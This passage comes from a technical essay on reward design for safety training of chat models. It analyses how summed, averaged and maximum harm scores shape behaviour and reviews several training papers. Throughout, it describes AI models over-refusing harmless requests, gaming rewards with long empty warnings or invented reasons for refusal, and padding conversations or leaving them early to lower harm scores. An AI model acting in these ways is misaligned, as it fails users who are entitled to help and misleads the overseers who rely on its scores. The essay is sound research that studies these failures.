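| GPT-oss-safeguard, checking user messages | 29.55% | 55.48% | 76.04% | 23.24% |
| Untrained monitor | 54.55% | 34.25% | 80.00% | 94.25% |
| TrajSafe | 9.85% | 11.64% | 40.35% | 5.41% |

GPT-oss-safeguard intervened in fewer than a quarter of harmless turns, yet more than half of harmless users received an unnecessary refusal. This is probably partly because false alarms build up over a conversation. If each of four turns had an independent 23.24% chance of a false alarm, 65% of conversations would contain at least one. A rate that looks tolerable for single messages can be far too high for a conversation. The untrained monitor intervened much more often but caused fewer refusals, because many of its interventions were milder.

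TrajSafe's training reward has two halves. One is higher when the whole conversation contains less harm. The other depends on how often the monitor intervenes. If the user is harmless, the monitor gets full marks on this half only if it never intervenes. If the user is malicious, it gets nothing for never intervening, full marks for one or two interventions, and less for each one after that.

A monitor that steps in on every turn of a four-turn conversation and prevents all harm earns 0.7 out of a possible 1 if the user is malicious and 0.5 if the user is harmless. A monitor that prevents all harm with one or two interventions, and leaves harmless users alone, earns 1 in both cases, so constant intervention is no longer a shortcut. But the trainer has to know which users are malicious, which is easy with simulated users and much harder with real ones.

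The pattern was similar for a stronger chat model, GPT-5-mini. TrajSafe reduced the share of harmful conversations from 14.39% to 0.76% and raised over-refusal from 12.33% to 15.07%, whereas GPT-oss-safeguard left 6.06% of conversations harmful and raised over-refusal to 53.42%. A system can therefore become much safer without refusing many more harmless requests, but a chat model trained on a similar reward might still learn to refuse many more.

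### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless requests

After their first model had learned to refuse, Kim and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, with a separate reward. For a harmful request, a classifier rates the answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. The reward is 1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that rating. For a harmless request, a general reward model rates how well the answer does what the user asked. A model that refuses everything now gets the full reward on harmful requests but a low one on harmless requests.

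Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests in the training mix from 10% to 90%, and found that a larger share made the model safer but also made it refuse more. Adding harmless requests that sound harmful reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

This works well for single requests, but a conversation can start out harmless and become harmful. The weight-loss user starts with ordinary questions and later receives a plan for a dangerous fast. If the trainer labels the whole conversation harmful, the model isn't penalized for refusing the ordinary questions. The trainer would have to label each turn separately, and some turns would be hard to label.

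### Giving a bare refusal no credit

Another approach is to change the scale. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models on conversations, scoring the safety of each reply from −3 to 3. Dangerous replies score below 0, and a refusal without an explanation must score exactly 0. A refusal that explains the danger and guides the user towards something better can score 1, 2 or 3. On a separate helpfulness scale from 0 to 3, a refusal without an explanation also scores 0. The reward for a turn is the safety score plus 0.1 times the helpfulness score.

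Refusing everything then earns 0 in total, while a model that explains its refusals earns more, because the scale has room above 0.

The new scale alone was not enough. Zhu and colleagues measured how often a judge found a trained model's reply more helpful than the original model's. The trained model won only 20.8% of comparisons with no weight on helpfulness, 63.2% with a weight of 0.1, and 26.7% with a weight of 1. They suggest that a large weight disrupts the pattern of refusing first and explaining afterwards. It is still odd that rewarding helpfulness more made the model so much less helpful. They ran each test only once, so the best weight could easily be different in other settings.

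How the trainer combined the turns also mattered. With all turns weighted equally, which amounts to an average, the trained model won 27.4% of helpfulness comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues report that it refused too much. Weighting by the lowest safety score raised the figure to 52.0%. Both rewards also gave some credit for help and explanations, so this doesn't contradict the result that all three rules favour refusal when the reward counts only harm. The models had already trained on about 500 examples, roughly 60% of them refusals, which may have made them more likely to refuse from the start.

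### Labelling over-refusal as a failure

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats over-refusal as a failure. A reply earns 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. The method, WaltzRL, also trains a feedback model, which labels each reply as unsafe, over-refusing or acceptable and suggests changes if something is wrong. The feedback model earns a reward when the revised reply scores better than the original, provided its labels were correct.

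The experiment started with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of adversarial prompts, unsafe replies fell from 39.0% to 4.6%. On harmless requests that models tend to refuse, over-refusal fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training a single model on the same reward, without the feedback model, gave 13.2% unsafe replies and 11.9% over-refusal. Most of the improvement in over-refusal therefore came from the reward, and the feedback model mainly reduced the number of unsafe replies.

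By contrast, adding a classifier that turned unsafe replies into refusals increased over-refusal. Averaged over two benchmarks, the rate rose from 25.7% to 29.8% for the original model and from 8.6% to 14.9% for the single trained model. Zhang and colleagues tested only single requests, so they don't show whether the two models would keep this balance when a user returns to the same subject ten times. The feedback model gave feedback on only 6.7% of ordinary requests, so it would add little delay to most conversations.

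### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI used a different kind of reward in the safety training for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, one reward model scores a reply's safety and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A bare refusal earns close to 0 because it is safe but unhelpful, and a severe violation earns 0 however helpful it is.

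Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal. Otherwise, multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores can favour a harmful reply over a refusal. If the fasting plan rates 0.2 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, it scores 0.2, while a bare refusal scores 0. A reply that declines to plan the fast but offers a sensible meal plan might rate 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, giving it the highest score of the three, 0.6.

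OpenAI tested this reward by training two otherwise matching models, one to refuse harmful requests and the other with safe-completion training. Human reviewers compared the two models' replies to requests related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

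A comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with the older o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, gave similar results. GPT-5 Thinking was safe in 90% of cases and o3 in 85%. In the helpfulness comparisons, GPT-5 Thinking won 56% and o3 won 32%. These two models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence for the training method.

Failures also became less serious. A language model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to requests about biological risks as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But in the matched pair, the model with safe-completion training did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with illegal acts. OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably minor.

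A developer can also try to improve refusals after training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards adding explanations and constructive alternatives when it refuses, without changing which requests it refuses.

### Long, cautious and empty answers

Once a bare refusal no longer scores well, a model may learn to give harmless replies that don't answer the question, which is almost as easy. Suppose the weight-loss user asks how many calories they need per day, and the model replies with four paragraphs about how every body is different, the risks of crash diets and the importance of seeing a doctor. The model hasn't refused, and nothing in the reply is harmful, but it doesn't give the user a number.

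The next table shows the reward each scheme would give such a reply. The values follow from the scoring rules. For the product of safety and helpfulness, they assume the trainer uses the four-level helpfulness scale from OpenAI's evaluation, rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Minus the harm score | Separate rewards | Scale from −3 to 3 | Safe and not over-refusing | Safety × helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
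| Bare refusal of a harmful request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal of a harmless request | 0 | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long warning in place of an answer to a harmless request | 0 | Depends on the reward model | About 2 | 1, unless the judge calls it a refusal | 0.33 |
| Full answer to a harmless request | 0 | High | 0.3 plus an unclear safety score | 1 | 1 |

The instructions for the scale from −3 to 3 reserve positive safety scores for replies that reason about harm or steer the user away from it. They don't cover a good recipe that needs no warning. A judge who follows the wording closely could score the recipe below a lecture on dieting, and the model would then learn to lecture. The reward for being safe and not over-refusing gives a full answer and an empty one the same score if neither counts as a refusal. The product is much higher for the full answer than for the warning, but it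 is still higher for a warning than for a bare refusal.

Several training runs have gone wrong in roughly this way. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to hold medical consultations. Early in training, it repeated uninformative empathetic statements because these raised its empathy score. The developers limited the total reward for replies that were safe and empathetic but poorly reasoned, and they read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day to catch similar behavior.

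*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes overly cautious and overly verbose replies among its examples of reward hacking. In one, the model refuses to give advice on self-harm and then lists general tips on exercise and sleep. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), which isn't about safety, models trained against a small judge model wrote very long replies, repeated what the other person had said and asked needless questions. The researchers tried a reward based on length, but the models then exploited the reward in other ways. A much stronger judge model was harder to exploit.

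Rewarding explanations could also lead a model to make them up. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* describes models that reach the right decision about a risky image but invent the visual evidence for it. A chat model that gets a higher reward for explaining its refusals could similarly invent a reason, such as a nonexistent medical risk. A judge that only checks whether a refusal includes a reason would reward the invented one.

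These cases show that the shortcut is possible, but most are isolated examples, and none shows how often a model takes it after safety training on whole conversations. Researchers could measure this with lists like those of Zheng and colleagues, which are used to count the useful information in a reply, regardless of its tone. Each piece of information counts only once per conversation, so repeating it doesn't raise the score. A trainer could also use this score as a reward, but the model might then recite facts the user didn't ask for. The trainer would also need to know what each user really wanted, which is simple enough when a language model plays the user from a script but much harder in real conversations.

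## Averaged harm and padding with safe turns

A model that refuses everything scores 0 whether the trainer adds up its harm scores or averages them. Once a conversation contains some harm, the model can lower the average with a single harmless reply, but it can't lower the sum.

Suppose the first n turns have an average harm of M, and the next turn scores h. The new average is

(nM + h) / (n + 1) = M + (h − M) / (n + 1).

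The average falls whenever the next turn's harm, h, is below M, the conversation's average so far. This means a harmful turn can still lower the average.

In the weight-loss conversation, the harm scores add up to 1.0 after turn 5, so the average is 0.2. The recipe in turn 6 lowers it to 0.167. If the model instead gave a slightly misleading tip about vitamins, with a harm score of 0.1, the average would still fall to 1.1 / 6 = 0.183. Fifteen such tips would improve the average by more than a third, to 0.125, while raising the total harm from 1.0 to 2.5.

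### Leaving early and staying late

Before the first lapse the average is 0, so a further turn can't improve it and any risk makes it worse on average. The same rule therefore favours stopping early in a clean conversation and carrying on in a harmful one. The next table compares stopping now with ten more turns at an expected harm of 0.05 each:

| When the model decides | Sum if it stops | Expected sum if it stays | Mean if it stops | Expected mean if it stays |
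|---|---|---|---|---|
| After turn 2, with no harm so far | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.042 |
| After turn 5, with the fasting plan | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The sum favours stopping in both cases. The mean also favours stopping after turn 2, though by a much smaller margin, but it favours staying after turn 5. Staying could help a user who has just received a dangerous plan, if the model explains why the plan is unsafe. But a correction and a joke about salad both score 0, so the mean gives the model no reason to prefer the correction.

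The average also ignores the order of the turns. If a risky question is bound to come up, for example because the simulated user follows a script, harmless small talk lowers the average just as much whether it comes before or after a harmful answer.

Padding has diminishing returns. If the harm adds up to S after n turns, one more harmless turn lowers the average by S / (n(n + 1)). In the weight-loss conversation, the sixth turn lowers it by 0.033 and the 20th by only 0.003. A penalty of 0.005 per turn would make padding beyond 14 turns pointless. But it would also penalize useful turns and strengthen the incentive to end a harmless conversation early.

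A new lapse also raises the average less in a longer conversation. Replacing a harmless reply with one that scores 0.8 raises the average by 0.133 in a six-turn conversation, but by only 0.04 in the padded 20-turn conversation.

### What padding requires

To pad a conversation, a model has to keep the user writing. It could offer another recipe after each one, ask questions whose answers it doesn't need, or spread one answer over five messages. This should be easy with a simulated user who always replies. Real users can leave, so padding would work on them only if they found it pleasant or thought it necessary.

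Padding is also only a second-best strategy, because a model that always refuses or leaves at once has an average harm of 0. Padding helps when the model has already given a harmful reply or can't avoid the risk of giving one. Training can still reinforce padding, because GRPO compares conversations with one another and not with the best possible score. If every conversation in a group contains a dangerous reply of the same severity and no other harm, the longest has the lowest average, so training reinforces it most.

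Harmless text might also distract a judge from a harmful reply. The arithmetic here doesn't depend on this effect, since it assumes the judge scores every turn correctly.

### Dilution and offsetting

Safe turns can lower a conversation's harm score by dilution or by offsetting. Dilution spreads the same harm over more turns. It works only when the score is an average, and it can bring the score close to 0 but never to 0. Offsetting happens when safe turns score below 0, which can completely cancel the scores of harmful turns. It works whether the score is a sum or an average.

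When harm scores range from 0 to 1, harmless replies can't offset a harmful one in the sum. Suppose the judge instead gives −0.2 to every harmless reply. The weight-loss conversation has four of these, worth −0.8, so its sum drops from 1.0 to 0.2. One more harmless reply, such as a recipe, brings it to 0. The conversation then scores the same as one in which nothing good or bad happened, even though it includes the fasting plan. A credit for each safe turn has the same effect.

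Negative scores for safe replies are common because they let a trainer distinguish a barely acceptable reply from one that handles a dangerous subject well. Zhu and colleagues' scale runs from −3 to 3, where higher is safer, so when scores are averaged, a single excellent refusal can cancel the worst possible reply.

### A limit on average harm

The best-known case of offsetting involves averages over many separate prompts, not over the turns of one conversation. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score how helpful a reply is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. Crowdworkers labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and they also judged which of two replies was more harmful. Because the cost model was trained on both kinds of data, it should score harmful replies above 0 and safe ones below 0, with lower scores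 for safer replies.

Dai and colleagues wanted to make the chat model as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every reply at or below 0. They considered it too difficult to guarantee this for every possible reply with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost over all prompts and replies. During training, a multiplier λ sets the weight of cost relative to helpfulness. The algorithm keeps adjusting λ, increasing it when the average cost is above the limit. Once the average is below the limit, training does little to fix the harmful replies that remain.

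*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its example, the reply to one prompt has a harm score of −10 and the reply to another has a score of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit, even though the very safe reply does not help the person who received the unsafe one.

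They then looked for the problem in training. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, already had an average cost below 0 even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with the limit on average cost did not make the model safer on these prompts. In the last steps, about a third of the replies in each batch of 128 were still unsafe.

The final test results show the same gap between the average and the individual replies. Peng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Safe RLHF. Its average cost was −6.92, well within the limit of 0, but 23% of its replies were unsafe according to the same cost model.

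A stricter statistical test of the average would not solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) extends Safe RLHF with a final test on held-out prompts. The method releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is below the limit. This guards against a model that met the limit by luck. But suppose a model's replies have a cost of −10 on half of all prompts and 5 on the other half. With 10,000 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its average cost is about −2.4, so the model passes easily even though half its replies are unsafe.

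Their cost model also learns only from comparisons between replies. These show which of two replies is worse but not where 0 should fall on the cost scale, so a limit of 0 may not separate safe replies from unsafe ones.

### Counting only harm above zero

Peng and colleagues fix this by replacing every negative cost with 0 before averaging. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. The average can now be 0 only if no reply has a cost above 0. They call the method rectified policy optimisation (RePO) and prove that penalising the rectified average is equivalent to limiting the cost of every reply, provided the penalty can grow without bound.

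At each training step, RePO separates safe replies from unsafe ones. It trains on the safe replies for helpfulness alone, so a safe reply gets no extra reward for being more cautious. For unsafe replies, it multiplies the harm score by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from the helpfulness score. The weight grows whenever unsafe replies appear and never shrinks.

| Starting model | Safe replies before training | After Safe RLHF | After RePO |
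|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 43.99% | 90.58% | 96.08% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 41.59% | 76.74% | 91.46% |

These figures come from the cost model that also guided the training, so they could overstate how safe both methods are. GPT-4o judged replies to other prompts and rated fewer of them safe, but the difference between the methods was similar. With Alpaca-7B, it rated 51% of replies safe for Safe RLHF and 72% for RePO. With the Llama model, the rates were 46% and 69%. RePO also made both models slightly more helpful on average, while Safe RLHF made them slightly less so.

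Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the rectified cost, but their comparison doesn't fully isolate its effect. On the Llama model, their RePO run used a learning rate 2.5 times that of their Safe RLHF run. For Alpaca-7B, they compared their model with one that Dai and colleagues had released. The experiment on prompts that already met the limit is more direct evidence for offsetting, because training stalled where it should under the theory.

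Rectifying doesn't prevent dilution. The weight-loss conversation has no scores below 0, so its average is still 0.167, and 14 harmless turns still reduce it to 0.05. Dilution isn't a problem in Peng and colleagues' experiments because the number of prompts determines the number of replies. In a conversation, however, a model can improve its average by adding harmless turns.

Even so, a strict limit would prevent dilution, because padding can lower the average to 0.05 but never to 0. A penalty with a finite weight can't prevent it, since the penalty is smaller at 0.05 than at 0.167. In practice, Peng and colleagues capped the weight at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for the Llama model. A trainer who used a rectified average over turns with a cap like this would still reward padding.

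### An average inside the training algorithm

A trainer who sets the reward to minus the sum of the harm scores may still end up averaging, because the usual form of GRPO averages over the tokens (words or parts of words) in each response. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It applies this advantage to every token in the response and divides the total by the number of tokens.

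Suppose a wrong answer to a mathematics problem has an advantage of −1, which is divided by the answer's length in tokens. Training pushes against each token with a weight of 0.01 if the answer is 100 tokens long, and 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Long wrong answers therefore receive a weaker penalty per token than short ones. For correct answers, the same division favours short ones, because they receive more encouragement per token.

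*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and warned that it could make wrong answers longer and longer. Its correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by response length.

In the weight-loss example, with minus the sum as the reward, the original six-turn conversation and the version with 14 extra turns both score −1.0, which is 0.05 below their group's average. But if all turns contain the same number of tokens, the division makes the push against each token of the fasting plan 70% weaker in the 20-turn version. The algorithm discourages the longer conversation less even though its reward is the same, so this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense.

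### How much length changes in practice

Researchers have measured the bias mainly in mathematical reasoning, and they disagree about its size. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers to reach a target number. Under GRPO, its wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while its correct answers grew only slightly. When they used a simpler method to train the model on correct answers alone, its wrong answers stayed about as long as its correct ones.

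Learning from wrong answers seems to contribute to wrong answers growing longer. The model trained only on correct answers also made fewer mistakes over time, but its wrong answers did not grow in the same way. The growth therefore doesn't seem to happen just because an improving model fails only on the hardest problems, which take more working out. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, though, since it removes wrong answers from training altogether.

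*R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller change when it compared a model from early in GRPO training with a later one on 100 school mathematics problems. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, or 5%, while the average correct answer stayed at 212. The paper's GRPO models solved 81–89% of the full test, so probably no more than about 20 of the 100 answers were wrong. With so few wrong answers, the 14-token difference could easily be chance.

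The effect may depend on how much the lengths vary. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that GRPO with the usual division by length trained one small model stably and another unstably. The standard deviation of the lengths of answers to the same problem, divided by their mean, was 0.45 for the stable model and 1.10 for the unstable one, whose wrong answers also tended to be much longer than its correct ones. When lengths differ that much, dividing by them gives some answers far more weight than others. *MiGrATe* (2025) didn't use the correction from Dr. GRPO and gives the similar length of its solutions as the reason to expect little difference.

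The bias can even make answers shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its effect in GRPO is "not very significant", because correct and incorrect answers have opposite effects on length that roughly cancel. The effect was stronger in a related algorithm, GSPO, which limits how far each answer can change the model. In practice, GSPO discards more wrong answers than correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominates. In one experiment with a vision-language model, answers grew longer under GRPO but collapsed in length under GSPO, with all other settings equal. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data prevented the collapse.

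To correct the bias, Liu and colleagues multiplied each answer's contribution in GSPO by its length. The average answer grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for one text model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for another, and both models became more accurate. Length normalisation can change behaviour a lot, but the direction of the change depends on which answers dominate the training.

It doesn't always affect an experiment's conclusions either. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) studied how much models learn from correct and from incorrect answers. Repeating the experiments with the corrected version of GRPO didn't change the pattern of results. But that test measured accuracy, and a trainer worried about padding would have to look at length.

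### From tokens to turns

When a model is trained on conversations, the "response" is usually everything the model wrote in one rollout. If the trainer keeps the usual division, it affects a long conversation in the same way as a long answer. This follows from the formula alone.

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem earns the same reward at any length, so dividing by length can only soften its penalty. But when the reward is minus the mean harm, padding with safe turns raises the reward itself. In the first group of weight-loss conversations, the padded one's reward was 0.079 above the average, and training reinforced it.

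GRPO's division by length then works against padding. The conversation that stopped after turn 2 was 0.129 above the average. Dividing each conversation's margin above the average by its number of turns gives 0.065 per turn for the early exit and 0.004 for the padded conversation, a ratio of about 16 to 1. The averaged harm score therefore encourages padding, but GRPO's division by length gives much more weight to short conversations among those above the average. A padded conversation benefits from the division only when it scores below its group's average.

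Conversations also differ from answers in that a model can lengthen an answer by itself but needs the user's cooperation to get another turn. Conversation lengths may still vary a lot. In the group with 2, 6, 6 and 20 turns, the standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.8, between the values for Nohara and colleagues' two models.

The mathematical results show that averaging over length can change how long a model's responses are, but they don't provide an estimate of padding in chat. Researchers could test for padding by giving a trained model two versions of the same conversation, one clean and one with a harmful reply already in it, and counting the turns that follow. A model trained on the sum should shorten both conversations, while a model trained on the mean should shorten the clean one and prolong the harmful one.

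### Fixed denominators

The obvious way to stop dilution is to divide by a number that the model can't change, and this works well inside the training algorithm. If GRPO divides every response by the same constant, as in Dr. GRPO, padding a conversation no longer weakens the training signal against its harmful reply. But long conversations then change the model more than short ones, so a few long rollouts can dominate a training step.

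Another option is to pool all the tokens in a group and divide by their total number, as *MiGrATe* does. Each token then has the same weight, whichever response it belongs to. But *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) shows that if the trainer also uses pooling to calculate the average that responses have to beat, long responses largely determine that average, which suppresses the signal from short ones. In the weight-loss group, the padded conversation would supply 20 of the 34 turns and so have 59% of the influence on the pooled average.

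A fixed denominator has a larger drawback in the harm score itself. If the trainer divides the summed harm by 20 regardless of the conversation's length, the original and padded conversations both score 0.05, so padding no longer lowers the score. But the conversation that stops after turn 2 scores 0 and is again the best in the group by a clear margin. Dividing by a constant only rescales the sum, so it restores the sum's full incentive to end the conversation early.

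If all conversations have the same length, neither problem arises, because the sum and the mean rank them identically and the model can't end a conversation early or add turns. The model may still be able to fill the available turns with safe chatter, leaving the user no time for a difficult question. Unlike dilution, this reduces the harm the model does, but it leaves the user worse off. A simulated user who asks a fixed list of questions would prevent this, but couldn't react to what the model says.

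A trainer who uses the sum can also assign credit turn by turn. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain the standard argument in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*: a reply can't affect rewards that came before it, so training can ignore those rewards when it adjusts that reply. On average, this doesn't change the direction of learning. Under the sum, the harmless turns after the fasting plan would then receive no blame for it and no credit for diluting it. The same step can't remove the incentive to pad under the mean, because each later turn increases the number the trainer divides by and so reduces how much the earlier harm counts.

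### Harm per user

A trainer or evaluator can also add up the harm each user receives and average the totals over users. Suppose one user has the original weight-loss conversation, with a total harm of 1.0, and another has 94 harmless turns about gardening. Pooling all 100 turns gives an average harm of 0.01. Averaging within each conversation first, then across the two, gives 0.083. Averaging the two users' totals gives 0.5.

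If the gardening conversation grows by another hundred turns, the pooled average falls to 0.005, while the other two figures stay the same. If the weight-loss conversation grows by 14 harmless turns instead, the pooled average and the average of the two conversations both fall, but the total per user stays the same. Padding can't improve that total because the model doesn't control the number of users.

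Counting harm per user rather than per conversation also gives the model less incentive to end a chat abruptly. The user may open a new chat and ask the same question again, and both chats would count towards the same total. In training, this would require simulated users who can come back. With real users, the developer would have to link their conversations, which raises privacy concerns. Users who give up or look for advice elsewhere would still drop out of the count.

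Each user's total is again a sum, so a model can lower it by leaving early or refusing, and the trainer needs a separate reward for help. Averaging over users can also make a grave harm to one person look small. A thousand users with a total of 0.001 each have the same average as 999 users with no harm and one user with a total of 1. A trainer can't determine which of these is worse from the number of turns or users.

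## Worst-case harm and what follows the first lapse

When a conversation's harm score is an average over its turns, many harmless turns can keep the score low despite one grave harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same problem in a different kind of reward, a weighted checklist for single answers, where an answer that misses a critical item can recover the lost points by meeting several easy ones. Using the maximum instead of the average prevents this, because harmless turns can't lower it, but the score then depends only on the worst turn.

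### What a new turn costs

The running maximum, M, is the highest harm score so far. If the next turn scores h, it adds max(h − M, 0) to the conversation's maximum. A turn therefore costs only the amount by which it exceeds the worst turn before it:

| Turn | Harm score | Running maximum before the turn | Added to the sum | Added to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How the body uses energy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
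| 2. More on energy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Low calorie target | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4. Shopping list | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Fasting plan | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 6. Recipe | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the same formula to train simulated robots that must stay within a safety limit at every step. A separate limit for each step takes a great deal of computation in long episodes. The increases in the running maximum cost can be summed, so the trainer needs only one limit, on their total. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) describes limiting the maximum cost as a widely used idea in safe reinforcement learning.

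This kind of limit suits a self-driving car that must never hit anything, but much can still happen in a conversation after the first serious mistake.

### After the first lapse

Once the fasting plan has scored 0.8, the model receives no further penalty for replies that score 0.8 or less. If the user asks how to hide the fast from their family, and the model gives advice that scores 0.7, the maximum stays at 0.8. A reply that scores 0.9 raises it by only 0.1. After a reply that scores 1, no later reply can raise it further.

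Correcting the mistake doesn't improve the score either. Suppose the model uses turn 6 to explain that the plan was dangerous and that the user should see a doctor. The maximum is still 0.8, the same as if the model had given a second dangerous plan. The sum doesn't fall after a correction either, but a second dangerous plan would add another 0.8 to it, so the correction still scores better than a repeat.

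A tie doesn't reward the model for doing harm. If the original conversation and its three variants form a GRPO group, the one that stops after turn 2 has a reward of 0 and the others each have −0.8, for an average of −0.6. The conversations with one lapse and two lapses are equally far below that average, so training discourages them equally and doesn't teach the model either to continue or to stop after a lapse.

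After the first lapse, what the model learns to do depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose the trainer adds 0.01 for every reply that seems useful, including the advice on hiding the fast. That advice then scores 0.01 better than a refusal. Before the lapse, the harm score would have outweighed this bonus many times over.

Long adversarial conversations, like those of Salmani and Lewis, can contain many turns after the model's worst reply, and these don't affect its harm score. For example, if the worst reply comes in turn 6 of a 51-turn conversation, the remaining 45 turns don't change the score.

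A trainer might even stop generating a conversation after the first lapse. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shortcut for when a model solves a mathematics problem many times and takes a vote. The method tracks the model's confidence over stretches of about 2,000 tokens and abandons a solution when confidence falls below a threshold. Later tokens can't raise the lowest value already reached, so finishing the solution wouldn't bring it back above the threshold. The method generates up to 84.7% fewer tokens. In safety training, the same shortcut would save computing time, but the model would get no practice in responding well after a mistake.

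The running maximum also changes the incentive to end a conversation early. The next table shows how much ten more turns with an expected harm of 0.05 each add to the expected score:

| When the model decides | Sum | Maximum, if every reply scores 0.05 | Maximum, if one reply in 20 scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After turn 2, with no harm so far | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| After turn 5, with the fasting plan | 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 |

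When the harm score is the maximum across turns, ending the conversation improves the expected score most when no harm has occurred yet and the risk is of a rare, severe lapse. After the fasting plan, ending the conversation improves it little. This is better for a user who needs help, but the score gives very little incentive to make the remaining turns safe.

### Steady moderate harm

A conversation in which all six replies score 0.5 has a sum of 3.0 and a mean of 0.5. The weight-loss conversation has a sum of 1.0 and a mean of 0.167, so the steady conversation is three times as harmful under both rules. But its maximum is only 0.5, against 0.8 for the weight-loss conversation, so a model trained on the maximum would learn to prefer the steady one.

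This may be the right choice if a score of 0.5 means a week of tiredness and 0.8 means a hospital stay. But moderate harms can build on one another. A user whom the model encourages to eat too little, exercise too much and skip a medicine may be in more danger than any one of those replies would suggest, and the sum at least counts all three.

When a conversation's harm score is the maximum over its replies, the first reply at 0.5 raises the score to 0.5, and five more at that level don't change it. If the model can't avoid one moderately harmful reply, training on this score doesn't discourage it from giving more that are equally harmful.

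The numbers on the harm scale also matter, because training compares average rewards over many conversations. Suppose one policy has a maximum harm score of 0.5 in every conversation, while another has 0 in half of them and 0.8 in the rest. The second policy has the better average, 0.4. If severe lapses scored 1 instead of 0.8, both averages would be 0.5. Whether training favors frequent moderate harm or rarer severe harm can depend on how the developer numbered the levels.

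### False alarms in long conversations

Now suppose that the model never does any harm, but the judge wrongly gives 0.8 to 2% of its replies, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false alarm in n turns is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Harmless turns | Chance of a false alarm | Expected maximum | Expected sum | Expected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.016 |
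| 40 | 55% | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.016 |

Over 40 turns, a flawless model is more likely than not to receive a bad score. The maximum therefore favours short conversations even when longer ones carry no real risk. The effect is slightly weaker than under the sum, because a second false alarm adds nothing to the maximum. The expected mean doesn't change with length.

Real failures accumulate in the same way. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) multiplies guarantees for single turns to get a guarantee for a whole conversation. If a model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe in each turn, it has at least a 60% chance of staying safe for 10 turns, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. The guarantee stays above 90% for only two turns. These figures are lower bounds against an attacker who adapts to the model's replies, so the actual chances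 could be much higher.

The judge's mistakes may be correlated within a conversation. A judge that mistakes the word "fasting" for a sign of harm could flag several replies in a conversation about Ramadan and none in most others. In the extreme case, it wrongly flags every reply in 2% of conversations and none in the rest, so the chance of a false alarm doesn't depend on a conversation's length. Training would then put less pressure on the model to keep conversations short, but it could teach the model to avoid the subject of fasting.

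False alarms can also hide real harm. If the judge wrongly gives 0.8 to the second reply about energy, the dangerous plan in turn 5 adds nothing to the maximum. A trainer can reduce this problem by having a more careful judge check the worst-scoring turn of each conversation, then the next worst if that turn proves harmless. Most conversations would need only a few checks, because the other scores don't affect the maximum.

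### Why the best reply depends on earlier scores

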